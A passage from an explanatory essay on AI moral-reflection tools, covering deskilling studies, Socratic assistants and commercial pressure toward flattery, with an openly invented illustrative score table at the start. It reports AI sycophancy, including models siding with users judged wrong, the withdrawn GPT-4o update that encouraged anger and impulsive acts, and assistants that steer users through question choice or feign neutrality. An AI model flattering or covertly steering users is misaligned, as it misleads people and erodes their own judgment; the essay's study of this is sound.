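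| Invented average scores | Before | During the exercise | Without help, same day | Without help, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant group | 50 | 72 | 51 | 49 |
| Printed-guide group | 50 | 58 | 56 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | +14 | −5 | −6 |

A developer who measured only performance during the exercise could truthfully advertise a 14-point advantage. But people who used the assistant did worse than the other group as soon as they lost access to it, and were still six points behind a month later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a real trial with the same reversal. Among about 1,000 high-school students, those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and 17% worse on an exam without it.

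Without the second group for comparison, the tool would have seemed almost harmless, because the assistant group's score fell by only one point over the month. Most of the harm was the learning that the assistant group missed, because the assistant found the mistakes for them while the second group practised.

The trial also needs enough participants. If individual scores typically vary by 15 points around the average, the margin of error on each difference is about three points, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 people in each group, the margin would be nearly eight points, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the tool had done any harm.

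Whether people should use this assistant depends partly on how often they will have it. They gain 14 points on the arguments they judge with its help and lose 6 on the rest. If *p* is the share of future arguments they judge with its help, and all mistakes are equally serious, the tool helps on average when 14*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), which means they must have it for more than 30% of arguments.

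The calculation works because the researchers know where the mistakes are. To test a tool for reflecting on values, they could keep the two groups and the three stages but replace the score with several measures, such as blind ratings of people's reasons and opponents' ratings of how well people described the opponents' view. They should report the results separately, because a single average could hide a gain of 14 points and a loss of six.

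The 30% threshold would also be too low for such a tool. A user who gets worse at spotting bad arguments without help will also find it harder to notice when the assistant gives them one.

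## Do these tools strengthen people's own judgment or replace it?

AI tools can do either. In experiments on schoolwork and programming, people who let AI do the reasoning tended to do worse once they had to work without it. In one large trial, an AI tutor that held back the answers avoided that harm. Almost nobody has tested whether AI affects moral judgment in the same way, so the worry that AI will weaken it rests mainly on philosophical arguments and comparisons with other skills.

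### What "strengthen" and "replace" mean

A person making a decision has to settle what the question is, find reasons and choose. A tool can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to the person. It can also affect how well the person later decides without the tool. The table applies these distinctions to the committee member voting on the Ohio bill.

| | The tool strengthens judgment | The tool replaces judgment |
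|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The member decides that the main issue is who pays for harm | The tool treats the vote as a question about consciousness, and the member never considers who pays |
| Who supplies the reasons? | The member gives reasons, and the tool tests them | The tool gives reasons, and the member repeats them |
| Who decides? | The member weighs the tool's points and sometimes rejects them | The member votes as the tool recommends every time |
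| What can the member do later without the tool? | Handle a new bill better than they otherwise would have | Handle it no better, or worse |

The last row is the best test of a lasting effect. A tool strengthens people's judgment if using it makes them better at making new decisions alone than they would have been without it, and replaces their judgment if it does part of the work but leaves them no better. The comparison with not using the tool matters because people who didn't ask an AI might have thought hard about the question for a week, or not thought about it at all.

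A tool can do well in one row and badly in another. For example, a member may always keep the final vote but take the question and every reason from the machine. A tool that supplies most of the reasons in one conversation might still teach the member to find reasons next time, as a good lecture does. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) also separates such effects, asking whether a tool changes people morally, whether it respects their autonomy, and whether it hinders their moral skills.

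It is sometimes fine for a tool to replace a person's judgment. *AI as IA* gives the example of Theodore, who wants to invest for retirement but doesn't want to learn how. He can reasonably leave most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spend his time on something else. Morality seems different, because someone who always followed a moral adviser on serious questions, and could only repeat its explanations, would arguably have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

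One way to resist this conclusion is to count the adviser as part of Theodore's mind. According to the "extended mind" thesis, an outside object can be part of how a person thinks if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and if the person accepts its information more or less automatically. Theodore would then be reasoning whenever his adviser reasons about ethics. The thesis is controversial, and it does little to answer the critics, because automatic acceptance is what worries them. If the adviser were part of Theodore's mind, a software update could also change his moral outlook overnight without his having thought about anything.

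### Why a correct verdict may not be enough

Philosophers call it "moral testimony" when one person tells another that something is right or wrong, and "pure" moral testimony when they give no reasons. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why relying on pure moral testimony can seem odd. Many people think a person should decide for themselves whether eating meat is wrong, but few would object if that person took a friend's word that animals can suffer.

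Her explanation is that people should aim to understand why something is right or wrong, and she defines this understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose a verdict machine correctly tells Ruth not to approve Colin's false expense claims. To understand why, she would also need to be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why approving them is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out that approving them is wrong from the fact that they are false;
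4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a backdated contract, from the facts of that case;
5. give the right reason once she knows that approving the claims is wrong;
6. do the same for the backdated contract.

The verdict alone gives Ruth none of these abilities. Hills thinks people mostly have to develop them through practice, as with know-how. The abilities would help Ruth judge cases she hasn't asked the machine about. They also affect the moral worth of what she does. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right.

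Hills thinks some people should practise judging for themselves rather than rely on moral testimony, while others would do better to find someone wiser and do as they say. She compares this with drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one would be unwise to copy them.

She also has no objection to advice that a person critically assesses, because assessing it exercises the same abilities. Her argument applies to tools that give only verdicts, but it may also apply to tools that explain every recommendation, if users skip over the reasons and treat the advice as pure testimony. In the experiments on the bridge dilemma and on everyday conflicts, advice without reasons was about as persuasive as advice with good ones.

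*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, describes another objection from the philosopher Iskra Fileva that concerns the community more than the individual. Fileva thinks everyone has a duty to use their own moral reasoning, because a community is more likely to find moral truths if many people question its authorities. People who merely defer free-ride on others' efforts. This argument is stronger for AI than for human advisers, because people who ask the same model may all get the same wrong answer.

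### Does moral skill fade without practice?

People who already have good moral judgment might also lose it. Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology could weaken or improve the moral skills that practical wisdom and good character depend on. These skills include noticing what matters in a particular situation and working out how a principle applies to it. Even a committed utilitarian needs them, because a rule alone doesn't determine which facts are relevant to it. Vallor thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour improvement.

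Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this with navigation, where research has linked habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory. A driver who loses the ability to read a map may have gained something more useful in return. But they argue that getting better at cooking or driving couldn't make up for losing the ability to make moral judgments, because that ability is part of being human.

How well the comparison with GPS holds depends on how much practice the AI tool removes. A driver with GPS may do almost no navigating, but someone who asks an AI about a few hard dilemmas a year still makes moral judgments every day in dealing with children, colleagues and strangers. Their skill at everyday fairness might not decline. Their skill at rare, difficult decisions is more likely to, because people get few chances to practise it and these are the decisions they are most likely to ask an AI about.

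The harm may also occur in institutions. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions are able to do. For example, a legislature that used AI briefings as a reason to cut its hearings and research staff would be less able to examine a bill like Ohio's, even if every member's private judgment stayed the same.

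### Advisers that know their users too well

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* proposes training a language model on a person's own writing, so that it can point out how their values have shifted and help them reflect on who they want to be. Leuenberger (2025) opposes personalised advisers of this kind in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues summarise her argument, such an adviser would extrapolate conservatively from the user's existing commitments and leave less room for moral development.

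Suppose a legislator has opposed every new regulation for ten years. An adviser trained on their speeches would probably recommend voting against the next one, even if it was the first that made the legislator doubt that stance. Leuenberger would prefer a generalist adviser that shows users competing points of view.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalisation. He argues that an adviser with a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, would treat every doubt the user had as something to argue away. This is a fair criticism of an adviser that promotes one theory, but it doesn't apply to one that sets out several.

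Lang also explains why personalisation is difficult. He imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to be. It recommends whatever seems likely to bring them closer together. Suppose a user who had hoped to become a vegetarian again now says they no longer care about it. The adviser might have misunderstood them, they might have changed their mind, or they might be making excuses to eat meat. Sticking to the old goal would block real change, but accepting whatever the user says would encourage them to give up a value whenever it becomes inconvenient.

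His solution is for the user and the adviser to exchange reasons, with the adviser demanding more justification for a change that is sudden, large or poorly explained. The user would keep the final decision. This should catch many excuses, but it also favours old values over new ones that the user can't yet defend. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. Huck couldn't have justified the change to an adviser that knew his stated principles, and it might have talked him out of doing the right thing.

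*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) objects to Lang's proposal on political grounds, arguing that personalised advice can turn an injustice into a self-improvement project. An overworked nurse who asks how to become more patient may get excellent coaching when the real problem is that the hospital has too few nurses. A good friend might point this out, but an adviser that measures success by how close the nurse is to their ideal self has less reason to.

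### People already take moral advice

People have long taken moral guidance from friends, clergy and experienced colleagues. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is generally nothing wrong with this. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's family has offered less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more. They must pay whatever their parents don't, so they have a reason to decide that it is fair. Asking a friend with nothing at stake seems wiser than trusting their own judgment.

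An adviser may also be better at making a particular moral distinction than the person seeking advice. Sliwa describes Anna, who wants to be polite but can't always tell when an email sounds rude, so she relies on a friend who can. Following advice in this way can be a form of practice, because Anna may over time learn to recognize rude emails herself, much as a doctor learns to read X-rays by consulting a more experienced colleague.

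Some cases of moral testimony seem disturbing, such as when Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save the child. Sliwa argues that Sam's failing is that he didn't already know the answer, and that since he didn't, phoning was better than guessing.

Refusing good advice can also do harm. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to Hills, accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored it. If Ruth rejects the machine's correct verdict, she gains no understanding and may approve the false claims. Such mistakes often harm other people. The drowning child needs to be rescued, whether or not Sam grasps the reasons for himself.

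These replies show that taking moral advice is often sensible, but they depend on the adviser being good. Tom and Sara trust a friend whose judgment they have seen in other situations. They can infer much less about an AI's moral judgment from its record on factual questions, and a sycophantic model may adopt the bias they wanted a second opinion to correct. An AI is also available for every decision, unlike a friend, so it could take over far more of a person's practice at making moral judgments.

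### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two ways of learning from someone else: as an authority, or as a source of what they call inspiration. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices rain. If he tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, and he acts as an authority. If he points at the window instead, she sees the rain for herself, and he acts as a source of inspiration.

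Landes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral adviser. An "authority machine" gives users instructions they are expected to follow, while an "inspiration machine" draws users' attention to something and leaves them to judge it. They count verdict machines and advisers that apply the user's own principles as authority machines, and they favour the Socratic assistant because it makes users work through the reasons. They hold that a tool improves people morally only if it improves their motivation to do what they ought to do, so better behaviour alone isn't enough.

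Inspiration has an important advantage when nobody knows how reliable the source is. In another example, Rahij jokes, as he always does, that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. This time the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. She didn't have to trust Rahij, because she could check the analysis herself. A language model could be useful in the same way even if its moral verdicts deserved no trust.

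However, Sonja can check by looking out of the window or redoing her calculation. A user who suddenly "sees" that AI systems deserve rights has no similar way to check, and the feeling of insight may be mistaken. Inspiration spares people from relying on the machine's authority, but they still have to rely on their own ability to tell a good moral argument from a bad one, which may be what they wanted help with.

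A reply's wording doesn't settle which kind of machine it comes from. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, and a flat statement that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure might make a user notice that they had been relying on a poor reason. The difference depends on whether the user treats the reply as something to think about. The machine therefore needs to be credible enough that people take it seriously, but not so credible that they stop thinking. Landes and colleagues admit that this is hard, since people expect digital assistants to make choices easier.

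### What happens to other skills

None of the following studies measured moral judgment. They show what AI does to skills that researchers can test more easily.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes the high-school trial in which GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. Some students practised maths with a plain chatbot, some with a tutor that had safeguards, and the rest with only their books and notes. Teachers helped prepare the tutor's instructions, which included the solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers.

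| Students practised with | Practice, compared with books and notes | Exam without AI, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% better | No significant difference |

The safeguards largely removed the harm, but the much better practice results didn't lead to better exam results. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. The safeguards would be hard to reproduce in a reflection assistant. The teachers could write good hints because they knew the solutions, but nobody can supply the answer to a question like whether an AI system has moral standing.

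Two trials of AI tutors in 2026 had opposite results. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*, eight weeks with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Teachers led the sessions, and stronger students gained the most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 instructors' courses at a US university. When they compared sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

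The trials differed in the students' ages, the measure of success and probably what students would have done without the tutor, so it is unclear why their results differed. Teachers' supervision may have helped in Sierra Leone. If it did, that is a bad sign for reflection assistants, which most people would use alone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a third trial, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor because students seldom used the tutor.

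Adults can also learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

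*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people who had worked with AI gave up more readily when they later worked alone. This could matter more for moral questions than for maths, because someone who gives up on a moral question can still vote, and may not notice that they stopped thinking about it early.

Evidence from office work is weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Workers also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and solving problems to checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. These are self-reports, and a survey can't show whether confidence in AI caused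 people to think less. Some of the tasks may have needed less thought.

All of these studies concern learning or effort, whereas Vallor fears that people will lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four centres in Poland, doctors began using AI to help them spot growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations without AI in which they found such growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. But it suggests that even experienced professionals may lose a skill within months.

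Moral judgment may or may not decline in the same way. It draws on many abilities, some of which people practise constantly. But people whose moral reasoning gets worse have no exam to reveal it, as students do when they have learned too little. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that studies of how moral advisers influence people are still scarce, and *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most of the evidence on artificial agents comes from single encounters in a laboratory. Neither kind of study could detect a skill that fades over years of using these tools. Researchers could look for such a decline by giving people new dilemmas before and after a year with an adviser and testing for the abilities on Hills's list.

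### Can a questioning tool still steer the answer?

Many philosophers who worry that these tools will replace people's judgment recommend a Socratic assistant, which leaves the user to supply the reasons and make the decision. But in the terms of the first table, the tool may still set the question.

Suppose two Socratic assistants question the Ohio committee member without ever stating an opinion. The first asks how people came to recognise that animals can suffer, what the member would accept as evidence of suffering in a machine, and how they would feel if the law had wrongly denied it. The second asks who pays when an AI system injures someone, whether a company could use a machine's legal rights to avoid liability, and what the member would say to the injured person. Every question is fair, but the first conversation makes the member more likely to vote against the bill, and the second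 more likely to vote for it. After either one, the member could honestly claim to have worked out the answer alone.

Like Volkman and Gabriels, Lang doubts that a Socratic assistant could be neutral, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Random questions wouldn't help much, since most would be pointless.

*Beyond argumentation* found in experiments that questions alone can shift the views of people who hold extreme positions. The questions may have improved their thinking, or may have made them less sure without giving them a better reason for the new view. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that repeated conversations with AI can shape users' values through its framing and vocabulary without the users noticing. CONSIDER's users can correct its summary of their position, but missing considerations are harder to notice than wrong words.

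A questioning tool could reduce the steering by first asking users to list what they think matters, or by showing them the questions it left out. Users could also take the same decision to a second assistant with a different set of questions. Researchers could measure any remaining steering by randomly assigning people to assistants like the two above and comparing their conclusions. If the two groups reached very different conclusions, the Socratic format would have hidden the assistants' influence instead of removing it.

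Socratic assistants can still be useful. Human teachers also steer students with their questions, and a student who learns to ask good questions can eventually question the teacher. An assistant strengthens its users' judgment if they start asking such questions themselves, including about issues it has never mentioned.

### When each outcome is more likely

A tool is most likely to replace judgment when it gives finished answers to people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot did this, as did the assistants that wrote code for Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Holding back the answer lowers the risk, but it is less clear that people who would otherwise have done the work themselves benefit from using the tool. Someone who would never have thought about the question has more to gain from a good tool.

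How people use the tool also seems to matter. The programmers who asked for explanations learned more than those who handed over the work. In Ming's small forecasting pilot, the people who used AI to check their own guesses did worst, which gives some reason to doubt Lara and Deckers' safeguard of having users answer first. Answering first probably helps only if people are willing to change their answers.

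Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that people who trust their own ability keep thinking critically, and people who know a subject well are better placed to notice a bad suggestion. But the Polish doctors' experience suggests that expertise may fade if people stop using it. Regular practice without the tool seems a sensible precaution, though nobody has tested how much practice people need to maintain their moral judgment.

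Other people may be the best protection against these tools replacing a person's own judgment. Teachers led the sessions in the successful trial in Sierra Leone, and *AI Moral Enhancement* argues that moral improvement has so far come from people discussing moral questions with one another. A committee member who tries out an argument on an AI and then has to defend it to colleagues will soon discover whether they understand it, while one who gets a recommendation before each vote and never has to explain it could go years without finding out. That is more likely if the recommendations are good, because the member would have no reason to stop using them.

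## Will companies build such tools, and will people use them?

AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to build tools that please people than tools that challenge them, partly because they can measure users' approval the same day. People clearly want to discuss moral and religious questions with chatbots, since they already do so with ordinary ones, but it is less certain that they want a chatbot to object to what they say.

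### Why a useful conversation can look like a failure

A company improving a chatbot can count thumbs-up ratings, ask users which of two replies they prefer, and see how often they return. It can collect this data from many people within days. But the benefits of reflection may take months to appear, and the company usually won't hear about them.

Suppose the Ohio committee member tries two assistants. The first praises the member's reasons for supporting the bill and turns them into a speech. The second points out that the reasons are all about who pays for damage, so they don't support the clause on sentience. The member is irritated and closes the window. Three months later a constituent raises the same objection, and the member has an answer ready. But the company behind the first assistant has recorded a thumbs-up, while the company behind the second has recorded an abandoned conversation.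 If both companies train their next models on such records, both models will praise users more.

This can happen even if nobody at either company wants to build a model that flatters users. Low satisfaction scores, like those for the Socratic model in Ming's study, would push developers in the same direction.

### A feed that waits for people's second thoughts

Forethought proposes an "aligned recommender system" to deal with the same problem in social media. Most feeds choose posts that will hold a user's attention. An aligned feed would choose posts that the user will still be glad to have seen weeks later. It would work roughly like this:

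1. The system gathers posts from people the user follows, topics they have asked about and other sources.
2. A few days after the user reads some of them, it asks which were worthwhile.
3. It compares these ratings with data that is easier to collect, such as what the user clicked and what they read next, and learns which behaviour predicts a good rating.
4. It uses those predictions to choose new posts, and also takes requests, such as for something challenging.
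5. It occasionally interviews the user in more depth to check that its predictions are still right.

The first difficulty is getting the data. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day might be willing to rate five a week, or one in every 280. They may also be a poor judge of which posts did them good. The system needs many delayed ratings before it works well, but most people won't bother to rate posts until it does. Forethought suggests starting with people who want such a feed badly enough to put up with a clumsy one.

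Advertising is another obstacle. If someone who would have scrolled for an hour takes the feed's suggestion to go for a walk after 40 minutes, the platform loses a third of the time in which it could show them ads. Subscriptions would remove that loss. Subscribers also periodically decide whether to renew, which lets them judge the service after using it for a while, although a flattered user may renew happily.

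Developers could build the feed as an add-on that filters an existing platform, but the platform might block it to protect its advertising income. A new platform would avoid this problem but would have to attract its own users. Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible, and that big platforms would have to respond if they started losing users to healthier feeds.

A reflection assistant could also ask people for their opinion a week later, but it would have much less to learn from than a feed. A feed can learn from thousands of posts per user, while a person may decide whether to change careers only once in ten years.

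### How users respond to flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

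The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving AI.

In the third experiment, people who talked to the approving AI were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgments were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the approving one.

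Participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair", so many probably didn't notice the flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but had no significant effect on how much it influenced them.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.) In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also measured only whether people said they would come back, not whether they did.

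*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether people like a chatbot more if it flatters them more than usual. They gave four versions of one OpenAI model different instructions, and 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions with one version. Separately, they tested how often each version still gave the correct answer to factual questions after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

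| Instructions to the model | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions that left the user less confident | Satisfaction compared with the first version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | 14% | – |
| None | 60% | 4% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 45% | 7% | +0.47 |
| Agree with and validate the user | 9% | 10% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the version that put accuracy first and found it less respectful, even though it had instructions to be respectful. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. This suggests that a company has little to gain from making today's models more flattering, but could lose approval by making them less so.

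People who used the accurate version didn't clearly get better results either. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

It's also unclear whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. If the problem is tone, designers may be able to fix it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm style narrowed the gap in how much people trusted the AI's integrity, but had no significant effect on the gap in how willing they were to use it again.

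Users can also ask for agreement without quite meaning to. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions after stating a belief, for example, that abortion is totally justified. They paired each belief with its opposite, so a model that ignored the user's belief would match it half the time. The models matched it 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic.

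But when the prompt asked for evidence supporting or challenging the user's view, the models gave the answer the prompt pointed towards 63% to 84% of the time. The figure was 75% even when the question was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. The models aren't the newest, and forcing them to answer yes or no leaves out much of a real conversation. Still, the results suggest that people can get objections from an ordinary chatbot by asking for them. A reflection assistant may be most useful to people who wouldn't think to ask.

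### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, a model receives scores for its replies and becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

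Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In its first statement on GPT‑4o's sycophancy, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a slight change in the model's manner could affect many personal decisions.

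This is unusually direct evidence that optimising for approval can produce flattery in a real product. It also shows that excessive flattery can harm the company that makes the product. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. Milder flattery may last longer because fewer people notice it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release when testers had serious concerns, even if user tests looked good.

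### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which people wanted personal guidance, from a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026. A second classifier checked these for sycophancy, using criteria such as whether Claude was willing to push back and to maintain its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where people have no agreed way to check the answer.

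Anthropic then changed its training data on guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was also "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

These are the company's own measurements. A classifier that detects pushback doesn't measure whether the pushback was justified, so an assistant that objected to everything would score well. But the results show that a company can reduce flattery when it decides to measure it.

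### What people already ask chatbots

Many people use AI for personal questions. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* analysed 5,370 Reddit posts from 11 forums, including ones on AI companions, mental health and four religions. People liked that chatbots were always available, didn't judge them, and let them talk without burdening a friend.

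Some people used chatbots much as the designers of reflection tools would hope. One Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby used AI to help make sense of the Heart Sutra. Another person told a chatbot character to hold them accountable for getting back to work. According to several posts, AI had helped people step back from their first emotional reaction and think more carefully about an ethical question.

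Other posts were more worrying. A Christian noticed that they were starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God, because its guidance came immediately. Someone looking for contradictions in the Quran felt that ChatGPT had confirmed their conclusions. Most of the Muslims and Christians who discussed the subject doubted that chatbots were reliable on religion, and some complained that AI tells people what they want to hear.

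The posts can't show how common any of this is, because people who write about chatbots on Reddit aren't typical users. They do suggest that one of the main attractions of chatbots is that they listen patiently and don't judge. A Socratic assistant could be just as patient, but some people would feel judged when it objected to what they said.

AI companies also offer learning modes that guide students with questions instead of giving the answer. But the Tennessee trial showed that people may seldom use such a tool even when they have it. An adult thinking about a moral question usually has nobody to make them use one.

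### Why a good tool may go unused

Some tools are hard to use. PhilLit, the literature-review tool for philosophers, runs from a command line, where people type instructions instead of clicking buttons. Programmers are used to this, but it will put off many philosophers.

People dislike interruptions, which is a problem for tools that act without being asked, such as guardian angels. These tools could also seem paternalistic, so Forethought suggests presenting them as a way to catch "silly mistakes" rather than to improve people's judgment. This might attract more users, but someone who signed up for help with typos may not welcome a question about their values.

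A dedicated tool also has to be noticeably better than the chatbot people already have. It might have a more suitable interface, learn from expert coaches, or use what users think later as its measure of success. Forethought admits that none of this may be enough, and in that case recommends trying to influence the companies that make the chatbots.

### When early trust is hard to undo

Trust lock-in can happen because people adopt tools they trust and tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought describes two ways this lock-in could start. Someone with a political agenda might build an assistant that only appears neutral. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre tool arrives first, then recommends itself and disparages its rivals because that is profitable.

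Reflection assistants could be especially hard to replace. After two years of use, an assistant might have detailed notes on a person's values, habits and past decisions, and a better rival would start without them. Cheng and colleagues' results add to the concern by suggesting that an assistant can gain users' trust faster by approving of whatever they have done.

Early adoption still helps, because it shows developers how people use a tool, makes the idea familiar, and may encourage others to invest. Forethought points out that some tool will come first anyway. That is a good reason not to assume waiting is safe, but it doesn't show that any particular early tool deserves promotion.

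The risk is lower for forecasting, because a newcomer can demonstrate its accuracy with a public record of predictions. Tools for thinking about values can't build a comparable record, but their developers could instead make it easier for early users to leave, for example by letting them take their notes to a competitor.

### Possible remedies

Philanthropic funders can pay for tools that wouldn't make money, and can wait months to find out whether the tools helped. Their main weakness is a lack of resources, since the best tools may come to need more computing power than these funders can afford. Forethought thinks it may be hard to find organisations that have both the money and the right incentives. Grants have so far produced working prototypes but little evidence that users benefit.

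Developers could also start in a niche where people badly want help. Forethought suggests starting with people who are unhappy with their social media habits, and with organisations in finance, law or healthcare that would pay to avoid expensive mistakes. But a tool built to prevent bad trades may never develop into one that helps people examine their values. Demand is uncertain even in these fields, since the spine specialists interviewed by Fischer and colleagues saw only limited use for a prototype that asks clinicians questions.

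Features inside existing chatbots would reach people who would never install a separate tool, but the companies that run those chatbots would still be watching their approval ratings. Claude has become less flattering, which is the best sign so far that this approach can work. Less flattery is useful for reflection but doesn't by itself help people work out what they value.

Outsiders could inspect how an open, auditable tool works and keep a record that could settle disputes about whether it deserves trust. But few users will read an audit, and publishing the software wouldn't reveal every consideration that the underlying language model tends to leave out. There is also little sign yet that people choose assistants because they are open.

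Independent evaluation is cheaper than building a rival product, so Forethought recommends it for organisations with good incentives but little money. Its main weakness is that tests may not match real use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that results can depend on whether testers use a company's app or its interface for programmers. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users often express distress or ask for reassurance.

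Companies have started to test for sycophancy themselves, but OpenAI did so only after a public failure. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before a model is released. An audit could keep a very flattering model off the market, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to build a good reflection assistant.
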